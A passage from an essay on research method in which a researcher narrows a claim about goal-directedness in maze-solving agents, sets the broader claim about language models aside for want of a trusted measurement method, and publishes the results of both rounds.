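The researcher can still consider narrowing the claim. The three agents that failed unexpectedly were all in mazes where the way around was longer than the agent could look ahead. The researcher could have measured this beforehand, so it is a legitimate limit to put on the claim, although they would need new agents to test it. The narrower claim would be that an agent finds a new route if it predicts and scores results, updates its map and looks far enough ahead. This is hardly more than saying that a search succeeds if it has a correct map and goes on long enough. It is probably true and may help someone who builds maze agents, but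 it doesn't explain what makes a system goal-directed, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

The researcher keeps the narrow claim as a working assumption about mazes, without spending another month testing it, and sets the broad claim aside. To test the broad claim on a language model, they would need to measure whether the model predicts the results of its actions before choosing between them, and they have no method they trust for doing this. They write a note saying that they will return to the idea if someone develops such a method and shows that it works on networks whose contents are already known, and that they will drop the idea if nobody has done so in a year. They publish the note with the results of both rounds, so that the next person to have the idea can start with the agents that kept walking into the barrier.
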